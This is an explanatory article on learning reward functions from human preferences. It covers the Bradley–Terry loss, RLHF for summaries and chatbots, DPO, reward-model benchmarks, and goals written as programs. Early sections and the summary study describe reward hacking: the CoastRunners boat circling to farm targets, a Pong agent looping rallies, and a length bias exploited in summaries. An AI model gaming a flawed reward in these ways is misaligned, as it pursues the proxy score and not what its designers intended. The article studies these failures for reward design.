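# Learning reward functions from human preferences: neural reward models and goals written as programs

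## Why people's objectives are hard to write down

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer infers an objective from human judgements. It belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a system by trial and error to get the highest numerical score it can. Somebody normally has to write the scoring rule before training starts. This is easy for a board game, whose rules already define a win, but hard for tasks such as cleaning a table or answering a question politely. Reward learning is meant for these harder tasks. Its best-known use is in chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits it with a decisive role in directing the large language models behind them towards human objectives.

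### A game with a rug and a bin

In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) let people explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and asked them to invent single-player games with a scoring system. One rule requires the player to stand on the rug holding a ball, then throw it so that it comes to rest in the bin.

An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, a robot or a piece of software. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as "fetch the nearest ball, walk to the rug, throw towards the bin". A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did over a stretch of time, such as one minute of play. When the agent is a language model, a written answer counts as a trajectory.

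A reward function gives a number to behaviour, higher for what someone wants more. Here it could give 1 when a ball thrown from the rug comes to rest in the bin, and 0 at every other moment. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the first step and r₁ at the next. A minute with five throws, two of which land, has a return of 2. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, follow the common practice of shrinking later rewards by a fixed factor per step, so that a point now counts for more than a point a minute later.

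Even in this toy case, a snapshot of the room is not enough to work out the reward. A ball in the bin looks the same whether someone threw it from the rug or carried it over, so the rule has to depend on what happened earlier.

### How a written reward goes wrong

Suppose a designer gives an agent a point for every second that a ball is in the bin. The agent's best policy is then to put a ball in by hand and stand still. Giving a point each time a ball enters the bin is no better, because the agent can repeatedly drop the same ball in and take it out.

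The more careful rule has a gap too. In the version that Davidson and colleagues wrote as code, a ball counts as thrown if it is moving while the agent is not holding it. A dropped ball also passes this test, and the same test is part of another of their rules, named "ballDroppedInBin". If the bin stood right beside the rug, the rule would let an agent score by leaning over and opening its hand, which most children would call cheating.

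The standard real example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. The company was training agents on CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal, and they included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

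The trained agent did not need to finish the course to score well. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, timing its laps to reach them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored 20 percent more on average than human players, and more than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

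The training worked correctly and the agent got a very good return, but the return measured the wrong thing. DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points for steps along the way. Designers add these because an agent that scores only at the finishing line may take extremely long to reach it by chance. But shaping rewards can change which policy is best, unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus gives every position a level, like height on a hill. The agent earns points for climbing and loses the same points for coming back down, so a lap that ends where it began earns nothing (ignoring the discount on later rewards). The targets in the lagoon were not potential-based, because the agent gained points on every lap.

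One agent in one game is proof that this can happen, but little evidence of how often it does. Many written rewards work. For example, Yu and colleagues mention a standard simulated walking robot, whose reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort. Designers can write this reward because a simulator can measure all three quantities directly. When no measurable quantity captures what the designer wants, the designer uses one that roughly correlates with it, as the targets did with racing.

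### Hard to spell out, or hard to agree on

There are two quite different reasons why a measurable quantity might be missing, and discussions of "human preferences" tend to run them together.

One difficulty is that people can often recognise success without being able to define it precisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Almost anyone can look into the pan and tell whether the robot succeeded, but the reward function has to take the robot's sensor readings as its input, and it is far from clear how to write "properly scrambled" as a formula over camera pixels and joint angles. People also recognise a backflip at once, yet Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious way to engineer a reward for it by hand, so they taught a simulated robot to do one from about an hour of human feedback.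 In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Lambert similarly observes that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it themselves.

Lambert also gives an example of the other problem, where there is no right answer to recover. He asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. A second careful observer would nearly always agree with the first about the egg, so the only thing missing there is a way for a computer to calculate their verdict. But a second reader may well disagree about the poem, and then there is no single goal to translate until somebody decides whose taste counts. Collecting more data does not settle this, and voting does not settle it cleanly. Lambert cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1950, which shows that no voting rule can turn individual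 rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking and still meet a few basic conditions of fairness.

Real tasks often mix questions of fact and taste. A rater who clicks "better" on a chatbot's answer judges its truth, which can mostly be checked, together with its tone and length, which are partly matters of taste. One person's preferences can also be inconsistent. Lambert points out that they drift during labelling and depend on how the interface frames the question. Some goals are vague even to the person who holds them. Davidson and colleagues give the example "I want to do well in school", which they would not know how to turn into a well-formed rule.

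### Where information about a goal can come from

If the designer cannot write the rule, other kinds of evidence are available. In the rug-and-bin game they might look like this:

- A written rule, which is the case so far: the designer writes the test for a scoring throw.
- Demonstrations. Someone plays for a while and the learning system gets the recording.
- Comparisons. Someone watches two clips of play and picks the better one.
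- Corrections. A robot arm starts its throw, and a person pushes the arm onto a different path.
- Plain language, such as "from the rug, please, and don't just drop it in".

Kaufmann and colleagues list ten types of feedback, including rankings of several trajectories, numerical scores and signals people give unintentionally.

These look like very different things, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that one formula can cover most of them. In each case a person picks one option out of a set. For a comparison the set is the two clips. For a demonstration it is every trajectory the person could have produced, for a correction every push they could have given, and for language everything they could have said. Each option stands for some behaviour: a push stands for the path that the arm then takes, and a sentence stands for the trajectories that fit it. The probability that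 the person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′ in the set. The parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the option with the highest reward. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which most training from comparisons is based on.

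Treating all feedback as a noisy attempt to choose the highest available reward lets a learning system combine a demonstration, a physical push and a few comparisons as evidence about the same reward function. But this is a strong assumption about how people choose, and it probably overstates how carefully someone judges their four-hundredth pair of clips.

Demonstrations have the longest research history. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of skilled behaviour and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would be the best available, or close to it. Many reward functions fit the same record, so every such method needs a further assumption to choose among them.

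The rug-and-bin game shows why the second half of that definition causes difficulty. If the demonstrator always throws from the left corner of the rug, the recording does not show whether the corner is part of the goal, a habit, or just where the light is better. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that the method needs good demonstrations, that it struggles to produce an agent better than the demonstrator, and that people often do not behave the way they would want a machine to behave. Christiano and colleagues add that some behaviour cannot be demonstrated at all, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's.

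### The source of a goal and the form that stores it

The list above covers where the information comes from, but not the form in which the computer stores it. That form could be a neural network, whose numerical weights are adjusted during training and which nobody can read directly. It could be a program with explicit tests, such as "the ball is in the bin". Or it could be a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary prose that a person or a machine uses to score each answer.

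The kind of feedback and the form of the reward function are separate choices, though people often treat them as one because certain pairs are so common. Comparisons are usually paired with neural networks because Christiano and colleagues combined them and much of the later work on chatbots did the same. But Christiano and colleagues describe earlier work by Akrour and others that learned from comparisons using a far simpler form, a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Comparisons can also select a program. For example, one candidate rule for the bin game might require a throw from the rug, while another accepts a throw from anywhere. If a person prefers a successful throw from the bed to a miss from the rug, that is evidence against the rule that requires the rug.

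Writing a goal as a program also requires no comparisons. Davidson and colleagues ended up with 98 games that participants had described in plain language, and the researchers translated each one into code by hand.

The complaints that each camp makes about the other are easier to sort out if the source of the reward is kept separate from its form. Kaufmann and colleagues report a worry that agents may learn to exploit errors in human judgement, which is a problem with the source. If raters prefer a clip that only looks like a successful throw, a program fitted to their answers can go wrong just as a network can. Two other complaints are about the form, and better raters would not fully answer them. Clark and Amodei, who proposed human feedback as one remedy for the boat, warned in the same post that a reward stored in a neural network might have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match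 no sensible goal. Davidson and colleagues object that reward estimates from neural networks are uninterpretable and can struggle to generalise.

### Three positions

The most widely used approach stores the goal in a neural reward model trained on comparisons. Its defenders argue from the egg and backflip examples that if people can recognise a good result but cannot describe it, the goal should be stored in a form that needs no description.

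Advocates of reward programs reply that people routinely describe goals, often elaborate ones, and that a person can read, take apart, recombine and run a goal written as code. A mixed approach writes the criteria down and has a language model judge each one. People can then read what the system is meant to look for, although a neural network still decides whether the criteria are met.

Part of the disagreement is about how much a set of comparisons can reveal about what someone wants, however the system stores the result. The rest is about whether to store it as a program or a neural network. The open questions are whether a program can capture grace in a backflip, whether a network can reliably capture a condition such as "from the rug, and only then", how many hours of human work each needs before it is accurate, and which remains reliable when an agent pushes hard for a high score. Supporters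 of programs can argue that a person can find the fault in a readable rule before an agent does. The CoastRunners boat race is a difficult case for them, because the game's scoring rule fits in one sentence and a team of specialists still took it for a measure of racing until the boat started going round in circles.

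## The case for a neural network trained on people's comparisons

The case for neural reward models starts from tasks such as scrambling an egg or doing a backflip, where people may be able to judge the result reliably even though they can't define a good one. If so, the designer should collect their judgements and have a computer search for a scoring function that agrees with them.

The argument for using a neural network as the reward function is that it can learn distinctions no one has named. Someone choosing between two clips of a backflip responds to the height, the rotation, the landing and probably some things they have no words for. If a designer builds the reward from named features, it can include only the features they thought of. A neural network can start from the raw image or text, and training adjusts its weights until its scores match people's choices.

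Comparisons are also easy to give. *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford's CS 224R, recommends asking "Which trajectory is better?" instead of "How good is this trajectory?" because it is easier to answer. Christiano and colleagues found that their raters were more consistent when they compared clips than when they scored them. They also tried labels from a program that knew the true reward and could score clips exactly. Comparisons still worked much better than scores on simulated robots, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari video games, neither was consistently better.

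### From choices to scores

The method is a loop:

1. Record the agent's behaviour, cut it into short clips, and ask a person which clip in each pair is better.
2. Assume that the person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.
3. Adjust the network's weights to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible under that model.
4. Train the policy to get a high score from the network.
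5. Collect new pairs from the improved policy, add them to the old ones and go back to step 3.

Write r(A) for the network's score for clip A, which is the sum of the rewards it gives to each moment of the clip. With two clips to choose from and β set to 1, the earlier choice formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives a simpler form:

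P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic curve, which equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and rises towards 1 as A's score exceeds the other by a wider margin. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve to predict who will win from the difference between two players' ratings.

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, explain the curve by supposing that a person perceives each option's reward with some random error and picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the curve follows exactly. Real raters are inconsistent in less regular ways, and behaviour that looks clever can fool them, so the model is an approximation.

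The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the network's outputs to an average of zero and a fixed spread. But rescaled scores still don't show whether the better of two answers is any good, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) objects that this makes it hard to set a trustworthy pass mark. Its alternative predicts a probability for each grade on a fixed scale.

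Step 3 is ordinary statistics. The probability of a whole set of independent choices is the product of their separate probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns "as probable as possible" into a quantity to minimise, the negative log-likelihood:

loss = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sum runs over every pair people have judged. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression, the standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, applied to differences in reward.

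### A worked example

Suppose the network gives two clips scores of 1.2 and 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is σ(0.8) = 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the person prefers the first clip and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if they prefer the second.

Training then reduces the loss by pushing the chosen clip's score up and the rejected clip's score down, both with strength 1 − P, where P is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. In the example, the person chose the clip the network favored, so P is 0.69 and the push is 0.31. With a step size of 1, the scores would move to 1.51 and 0.09. The gap would then be 1.42, so the network would predict the same choice with probability 0.81, and the next push would be 0.19.

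| Chosen score minus rejected score | Probability given to the person's choice | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1.42 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Pairs that the network already ranks correctly and confidently have almost no effect on its training, because there is little left to correct, while pairs it gets wrong have a large effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a built-in way of concentrating on hard examples.

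Training changes the scores indirectly, by changing the network's weights, and every clip's score depends on the same weights. Raising the score of one clean landing therefore also raises the scores of other landings that the network represents similarly. This is why a few hundred judgements can guide the scores of millions of moments that no person ever sees, but it also means a mistake can spread to similar clips.

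If a rater accidentally picks the wrong option in a pair that the network already scores 6 points apart, the push is almost 1, the strongest possible, and in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability becomes 0.9σ + 0.05, which never goes below 0.05 however far apart the scores are. The same mistake then produces a push of about 0.04.

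### The 2017 experiments

Earlier systems had learned rewards from human judgements in small problems. Christiano and colleagues tested whether the approach would work with modern neural networks on tasks that need thousands of hours of practice. They picked tasks that already had a scoring rule, hid the score from the agent, and used it only to grade the result.

The raters were mostly contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They watched pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds and could choose one, call it a tie or say that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The policy and the reward model continued training while the raters worked. The researchers trained several reward networks, three in most experiments, averaged their scores, and mainly asked people about the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. On some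 tasks, choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

For comparison, they also ran the method with a synthetic labeller, a program that answers each comparison from the true score in place of the human.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than the synthetic labeller's, and at worst about half as efficient. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also higher for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers worked better than synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

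The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 comparisons from the synthetic labeller were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents trained with the synthetic labeller improved a lot but never matched training on the true score. With human raters, the agent playing Qbert never got past the first level, possibly because the game's one- to two-second clips are confusing to watch. But human feedback beat the standard algorithm on the racing game Enduro. The game rewards overtaking, which an agent rarely manages by chance, and the raters tended to favour any progress towards the next car.

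The backflip was one of a separate group of tests that had no existing score to hide. With 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Another robot learned to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. With about 1,300, a car in Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic, although changes in the background disrupted this.

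These results matter most for the argument because they cover goals nobody had written down. They are also the least rigorous, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the videos. Even in the graded tests, each human-feedback result came from a single run.

The experiments also showed why step 5 of the loop is necessary. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model was trained only on clips of early, clumsy play. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in its training pairs, and an improving policy soon behaves differently.

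The process was cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### The step to language models

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. The usual automatic measure was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. It is a good example of a written rule that roughly correlates with the goal. ROUGE matched human raters' preferences about 57 percent of the time on summaries from ordinary models, but only about 50 percent, no better than chance, once the summaries had improved.

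Their reward model started as a language model. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and turns what it has read into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, to predict which comes next. To make a reward model, the engineer replaces this layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to produce a single number. In the usual version, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, the new layer uses the hidden state at the final token, when the model has read both the prompt and the whole answer.

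Everything else in the network stays in place, including whatever it has learned about grammar, facts and style from huge amounts of text. Training on comparisons then adjusts the whole network with the same loss as before. Starting with this knowledge is a big advantage over the 2017 networks, which had to learn to interpret images and predict people's preferences at the same time.

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons, which took thousands of hours of labelling. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write summaries, giving it one score for each finished summary. Human raters preferred its summaries 61 percent of the time over the ones the original posters had written. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent.

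Some of the improvement came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. When the researchers corrected for length, the preference rates fell by about five points. The comparison with imitation also isn't quite fair, because nobody spent the same thousands of hours writing better examples for the imitating model. The researchers acknowledged this and said they couldn't afford to.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gives its most direct evidence that a reward model can learn distinctions nobody has named in two tests on altered summaries. In the first, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, reversing who did what to whom. The larger reward model preferred the original 97.2 percent of the time. In the second, labellers improved summaries with the smallest edits they could. The model preferred the edited version 82.8 percent of the time,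 compared with 84.1 percent for a separate group of people. The labellers had detailed written instructions, but nobody had turned these into a formula or programmed a check for swapped roles.

A network can learn unwanted distinctions in the same way. The reward model gave a bonus for length that nobody had asked for. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the shorter version only 62.6 percent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 percent of the time.

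OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) extended the approach from summaries to instructions of all kinds. This sequence became the standard recipe for chatbots: imitate good answers, train a reward model on comparisons, then optimise the policy against that model. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the comparisons with a question about how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The answer "Just say you were busy" is rejected in favour of one that suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline.

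### Keeping the policy near its starting point

The optimisation in the last stage needs a restraint, because training will find answers that score well for bad reasons if there are any. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model would give it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 10 percent more likely than the original model to choose each of the 100 tokens in an answer, the logarithm is about 9.5, and with λ = 0.05 the penalty is about 0.48 points. On average, the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

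Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy. The second reason addresses the same problem that arose in Pong. Fresh comparisons fix that problem by updating the reward model as the policy changes, whereas the penalty limits how far the policy changes.

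The policy that gets the most out of this penalised reward has a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues derive:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

The best policy multiplies each of the original model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. If two answers start out equally likely and score 1.2 and 0.4, the best policy with λ = 1 gives the first answer 69 percent of the time, as in the worked example. With λ = 0.05, the odds in favor of the first answer are about nine million to one, although real training stops far short of that.

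Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy: r(x, y) = λ log [π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting this expression into the earlier loss gives −log σ(λ log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − λ log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)]), which depends only on the probabilities of the answers under two language models. The engineer can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The preference model is unchanged, but the reward is now implicit in the policy and can still be calculated. *RewardBench*, the first widely used test of reward models, evaluated implicit rewards of this kind alongside ordinary ones.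 At least in its basic form, DPO loses the new comparisons that would otherwise be collected on answers from the improving policy.

### How good the reward models are now

The main test of 2025 was *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench. It contains 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six subject areas, each prompt comes with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good answer the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The sixth area, called Ties, has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any one of the right answers.

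The highest score was 84.1, from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available scalar model (one that outputs a single number) with about eight billion weights. It beat much larger general-purpose language models used as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. A year later, *Skill-RM* (2026) still listed it as the best scalar model, with the same score. *Skill-RM*'s own system, in which a language model applies explicit criteria, reached 85.0. Scalar models are therefore no longer clearly ahead, but they are fast because each score takes one pass through the network.

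The scores behind this average are uneven. The Skywork model got 98.4 for spotting off-topic answers and 96.7 on safety, but only 66.3 for following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Most of its rivals did much worse on that part. Malik and colleagues labelled these answers with short programs, which can check for a letter without error in one line of code. The best available network still fails a third of the time, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use neural reward models for everything.

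Reward models have become much less biased towards style. RM-Bench, another benchmark, includes hard cases in which the worse answer is presented more impressively. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion weights scored 88.9 on the easy cases and 42.1 on the hard ones, worse than guessing between two answers. A version of the newer model with 8 billion weights, trained with a set of 40 million pairs, scored 97.6 and 93.5. The flaw that Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 therefore looks more like a problem with the data than with neural networks as such. But Malik and colleagues note that the labels in preference datasets can come from automatic checks and other language models as well as from people, so results on this scale aren't evidence about what human comparisons alone can teach.

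New kinds of task are still difficult for reward models. On *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which involves comparing long research reports, the same Skywork model scored between about 30 and 68 percent, depending on the measure.

### Whether a better score means a better policy

People train reward models to train policies, so a benchmark is only useful if it predicts how good the resulting policy will be. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse policies after training. This may be partly because developers had started to tune their models to the test. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves the first RewardBench out of one of its averages because test material is known to have got into training data. In a Stanford database of benchmarks, AIMS Lab's *RewardBench*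 page lists the test as saturated, with little room left for higher scores, and its *RewardBench 2* page lists the successor as not saturated.

Malik and colleagues checked their new benchmark against two uses of a reward model. The simpler one is best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one to keep. Across 113 reward models, with 16 answers per question, the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87.

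The benchmark was much less predictive for the other use, reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. That policy initially averaged 54.1 on a set of standard tests, and DPO on similar data raised the average to 60.3. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but suitable reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the one trained with DPO.

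Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or had trained on different kinds of prompts, even for reward models near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Results in specialised areas are weaker still. *PRMB* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, found a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N results, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow an individual user's taste. Scores on this benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older benchmarks tested alongside it.

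One reason accuracy predicts so little is that it measures only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly still provides a very weak signal if its scores are nearly identical.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers a more surprising explanation. In the simplest case it analyses, training pushes up an answer in proportion to its current probability multiplied by how far its reward is above average. Suppose the policy gives a mediocre answer 30 percent of the time, with a reward 0.2 above average, and an excellent one 0.1 percent of the time, with a reward 0.9 above average. The pushes are 0.06 and 0.0009, so training mostly reinforces the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy can stay stuck there for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model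 that scored the mediocre answer too low would lose points on a benchmark but help the policy escape. Other errors are harmless because they affect answers the policy almost never writes.

The proofs cover a simplified setting with one prompt and exact calculations, but Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They designed versions of the accuracy measure that give more weight to harmful errors. These versions usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. For now, developers can only find out whether a reward model will train a good policy by training the policy and evaluating it.

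## The case for writing the goal as a program

If the goal is a program instead of a neural network, anyone who knows the notation can read it before training starts. This is a large part of Davidson and colleagues' case in the 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* version of their study.

The psychologists and computer scientists behind this work wanted to explain how people invent goals, not to train a robot or a chatbot. In most reinforcement learning experiments, the goal is a state of the world, such as a red cube on top of a blue one, and a single snapshot shows whether the agent has reached it. People's own goals are often stranger. For example, Gareth Wild set out to park in every space at one grocery store, and no photograph of the car park could show his progress.

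Davidson and colleagues propose that a goal is a program that reads a record of behaviour and returns a score for progress. Wild's goal, for example, would be a program that counts the different spaces in his parking history.

### The parts of the language

The researchers wrote their programs in a small language made for this one purpose. They first tried an existing notation for planning problems, the Planning Domain Definition Language, and added new elements whenever a participant's game needed something it lacked. A finished program has up to four sections:

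- The set-up, which is optional, describes how the room must look before play. Some conditions last for the whole game, such as the bin staying on the bed. Others apply only at the start, such as balls lying on the desk, because the player has to pick them up.
- The "preferences" describe the events that matter in the game. The name comes from the planning notation and has nothing to do with preferring one clip to another, so they are called rules here.
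- The ending, also optional, is a time limit, a target score or a number of completed events. Without one, the game ends when the player stops.
- The scoring section turns the events into points.

Rules consist of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests of the game at a single moment. "The player holds the ball" and "the ball is moving" are by far the most common predicates in the participants' games. The words "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates, and variables let a rule apply to "some ball" or "every block" instead of one named object.

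Temporal operators put these tests in order. Davidson and colleagues define them as follows:

- "Once" means that a condition is true at one moment.
- "Hold" means that it is true at every moment between the step before and the step after.
- "Hold-while" is the same, except that other things must also happen in the meantime, in a fixed order. A ball that has to bounce off the wall on its way to the bin needs this operator.
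- "Then" joins the steps into a sequence with no gaps.
- "At-end" looks only at the final moment of the game.

The sequence operators translate into linear temporal logic, a standard logic for statements about the order of events, so their meaning doesn't depend on how a reader interprets the English word "then".

The scoring section can count an event every time it happens, only once, or once for each different object. Counting once per ball, for example, stops a player from scoring repeatedly with the same ball. The section can then add, subtract, multiply or divide the results.

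### Three balls in the bin

Suppose a player throws three balls at the bin from the rug, all three land in it, and each valid throw is worth 5 points. During the second throw, while the ball was in the air, the player stepped off the rug. In simplified notation, a program for a strict version of the game could look like this:

```
rule rugThrow, for some ball b and some bin h:
  then
    once:  player is on the rug, player holds b
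    hold:  player is on the rug, b is moving, player does not hold b
    once:  b is in h, b is not moving

score = 5 × count(rugThrow)
```

To score the second throw, the computer checks the recording moment by moment:

| Moment | Player on rug | Player holds ball | Ball moving | Ball in bin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | no | first "once" passes |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no | "hold" passes |
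| 3 | no | no | yes | no | "hold" fails |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | too late to count |

The sequence has to be unbroken, so the throw earns nothing even though the ball goes in. The other two throws pass every step, so the count is 2 and the program returns 10.

A program that used "at-end" to count the balls in the bin would return 15, because the final scene shows three balls but not where the player stood. A neural reward model that saw only the final scene would have the same problem. A network can also take the whole recording as input, so the problem isn't inherent to neural networks.

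The rule that Davidson and colleagues published, "throwInBin", is less strict than this one. It checks for the rug only at the moment before release, so it would accept the second throw and return 15. Which version is right depends on what the game's inventor meant by throwing from the rug. At least one participant invented a game that required staying on the rug while throwing a block onto the desk, without breaking anything on the desk. The two versions differ by a single condition in the "hold" line. Someone who notices it can change it and know exactly which throws the change will affect, which is much harder with the weights of a network.

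### Reuse, explicit meaning and execution

Davidson and colleagues claim three advantages for programs: people can reuse their parts, their meaning is explicit, and a computer can run them. Their evidence comes from the games people invented in the simulated bedroom. Participants earned a $2 bonus if one person could play and score their game with the objects in the room. The researchers excluded six games because they were unclear or underspecified and two because they were too complex to model, so the final 98 are somewhat easier to translate into programs than people's goals in general.

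People can make new games by combining old parts, which should make it easier to explain how they invent so many different goals. To measure this reuse, the researchers broke the programs into steps and ignored the objects involved, so that holding a ball and holding a block counted as the same structure. They found 126 structures. The five most common made up 47.5 percent of all uses, and three of those are enough to write a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. Half of the 126 appeared only once, which the researchers take as a sign of creativity. The repetition is weaker evidence of reuse than it looks, though, because the same team designed the vocabulary and translated the games, and could easily have turned two quite different descriptions of a throw into the same line of code.

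Because the programs make each goal's meaning explicit, the researchers could search all the goals for patterns. Participants usually chose balls for throwing and blocks for stacking. A few chose blocks for throwing, but nobody chose balls for stacking. One participant wrote that the beach ball should land on the bin, not in it, because the ball was too big to fit.

But a program can have an exact meaning without being easy to read. When the researchers later asked people to judge the games, they showed them plain English descriptions that GPT-4, a language model, had written from the programs. In the rug-and-bin rule, GPT-4 turned the test "not held and moving" into "the agent throws the ball", which hides the fact that a dropped ball also passes. The same test appears in a rule called "pillowMovedToRoomCenter", which GPT-4 described as the player throwing a pillow. The English leaves out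 a detail that a careful reader of the code might catch, so the study doesn't show that ordinary people can check a goal by reading its program.

The third advantage is that a goal program can be executed, which let the researchers test their translations. They wrote an interpreter, software that runs a goal program on a recording of someone playing. It turns each program into a reward machine, which tracks the player's progress through each rule. The researchers had 382 recordings because they had saved everything the participants did in the room.

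The 98 programs contained 249 set-ups and rules, of which 226 had been fulfilled by at least one participant. The researchers judged 11 of the other 23 to be possible but very difficult, and the remaining 12 used rare conditions that the interpreter didn't cover. Of the 98 participants, 86 had fulfilled at least one part of their own game, and 56 had fulfilled every part.

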